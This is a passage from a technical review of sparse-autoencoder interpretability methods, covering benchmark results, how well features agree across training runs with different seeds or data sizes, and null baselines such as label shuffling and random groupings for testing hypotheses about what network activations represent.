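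On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionaries scored above 0.95 for sufficiency and necessity and changed the model's answer as intended in more than 90% of edits. On a task of continuing repeated patterns, they scored above 0.9 and succeeded in more than 80% of edits in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs did worse on both tasks, although larger SAEs usually did better than smaller ones. In Gemma, for one group of edits, changing two features was enough in about 25% of cases with a dictionary of 65,000 features, compared with about 5% with one of 16,000.

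SAGE picks locations by their effect on the output, so it may overlook parts of the network where the gradient estimate is poor, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. SAGE has not become the usual test. SAEBench is now the standard benchmark, according to Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. It tests SAEs on selected concepts in ordinary language models, and no one has a complete list of the true variables in those models. SynthSAEBench has such a list, but only for artificial data.

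### Agreement between training runs

If two SAEs trained from different random weights learn the same features, the choice of features can't be due to chance in either initialization. A prediction score can't establish this, because different sets of variables can score equally well.

Ghosh and colleagues found that the two kinds of evidence can disagree. They trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens of activations, keeping the number of training steps the same. With 25 million tokens or more, the loss recovered was generally very close to its value at 500 million, although small differences would be hard to see with the zero-ablation baseline. Other SAEBench scores rose and fell without a consistent trend.

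They then paired each feature of a smaller run with one feature of the 500-million-token run to maximize the total cosine similarity, once using the encoder's vectors and once using the decoder's. The table shows, for Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that had the same partner in both pairings, and the share that also had both cosines above 0.7.

| Training tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: close match | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: close match |
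|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Having the same partner means little unless the match is close. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs will find the same features given enough data, but only under certain conditions. One condition is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. If several different dictionaries are equally good, more data won't determine which one a run finds.

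The table may even overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both members have the same position in their dictionaries, out of thousands. This is very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that, early in training, the directions in a JumpReLU SAE stay close to where they started, even when the variance explained has nearly reached its final value. Some matches could therefore come from shared starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues also have no second run on 500 million tokens, so their study doesn't show the most agreement one could expect.

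Ghosh and colleagues cite two studies of SAEs trained from different random starts. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and others found that the features that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they lie in small subspaces that do reappear. The runs would then agree on these subspaces and differ only in how they divide them. This supports using SAEs to find which parts of the activation space matter, but not to interpret single features.

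Agreement between runs shows that the data and the training method determine the features, but the features may still differ from the variables the network uses. Two runs can produce the same error, since training favours common features over rare ones in every run. Even the meaningless features that Makelov and colleagues found were more alike across runs than chance would predict.

### Nulls for a hypothesis stated in advance

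A researcher who predicts activations from named variables can apply the same checks. Suppose a text uses 10,000 equally common words, and the hypothesis is that a 768-dimensional layer represents part of speech, which has 45 categories. Suppose the activation actually consists of a vector for the part of speech, with variance 1, and a separate random vector for each word, with variance 9. A regression on part of speech would then explain 10.4% of the variance, which could be high or low depending on what it is compared with.

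| Comparison | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Part of speech, with labels shuffled among tokens, scored on new text | about 0% |
| 45 random groups of words | 0.4% |
| Part of speech, in an untrained network with a random vector per word | 0.4% |
| Part of speech | 10.4% |
| The 44 largest principal components | about 15% |
| Word identity | 100% |

Shuffling the labels measures how much the regression explains through its flexibility alone. On new text this is close to zero, so any variable with some relation to the words will beat it. A more demanding version shuffles the part of speech only among uses of the same word. If the score doesn't fall, part of speech predicted the activations only because it was correlated with the word. If every word had only one part of speech, this shuffle would change nothing, and the regression couldn't show that the network represents grammar separately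 from words.

Random groups serve the same purpose for encoding models as control tasks do for probes. If a researcher divides $V$ equally common words at random into $k$ groups of equal size, the groups explain on average $(k-1)/(V-1)$ of the variance between words, here $44/9{,}999$, or about 0.4%. Real text has a few very common words, which can raise this figure a lot, so the random groups should match the real categories in size and frequency. In the untrained network, the real categories also explain 0.4%, because its word vectors have no relation to grammar. Training therefore accounts for nearly all of the 10.4%. Word identity would explain 100% of the variance in both the trained and untrained networks, so training would account for none of it.

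The 44 largest principal components set an upper limit on the variance that any linear model with 44 variables can explain. This limit applies to part of speech because the averages of its 45 categories differ from the overall mean in at most 44 directions. Part of speech explains only 10.4% of the variance, but that is about two thirds of the limit. Each null should also be scored on the network's loss, because a hypothesis can preserve more of what the network uses without explaining more variance, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did.

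All comparisons should use the same tokens. It helps to report the first token separately, because massive activations there can dominate the variance. If the researcher tried 20 sets of variables and kept the best, the random baseline also has to be the best of 20 attempts. Otherwise even useless variables will tend to beat it.
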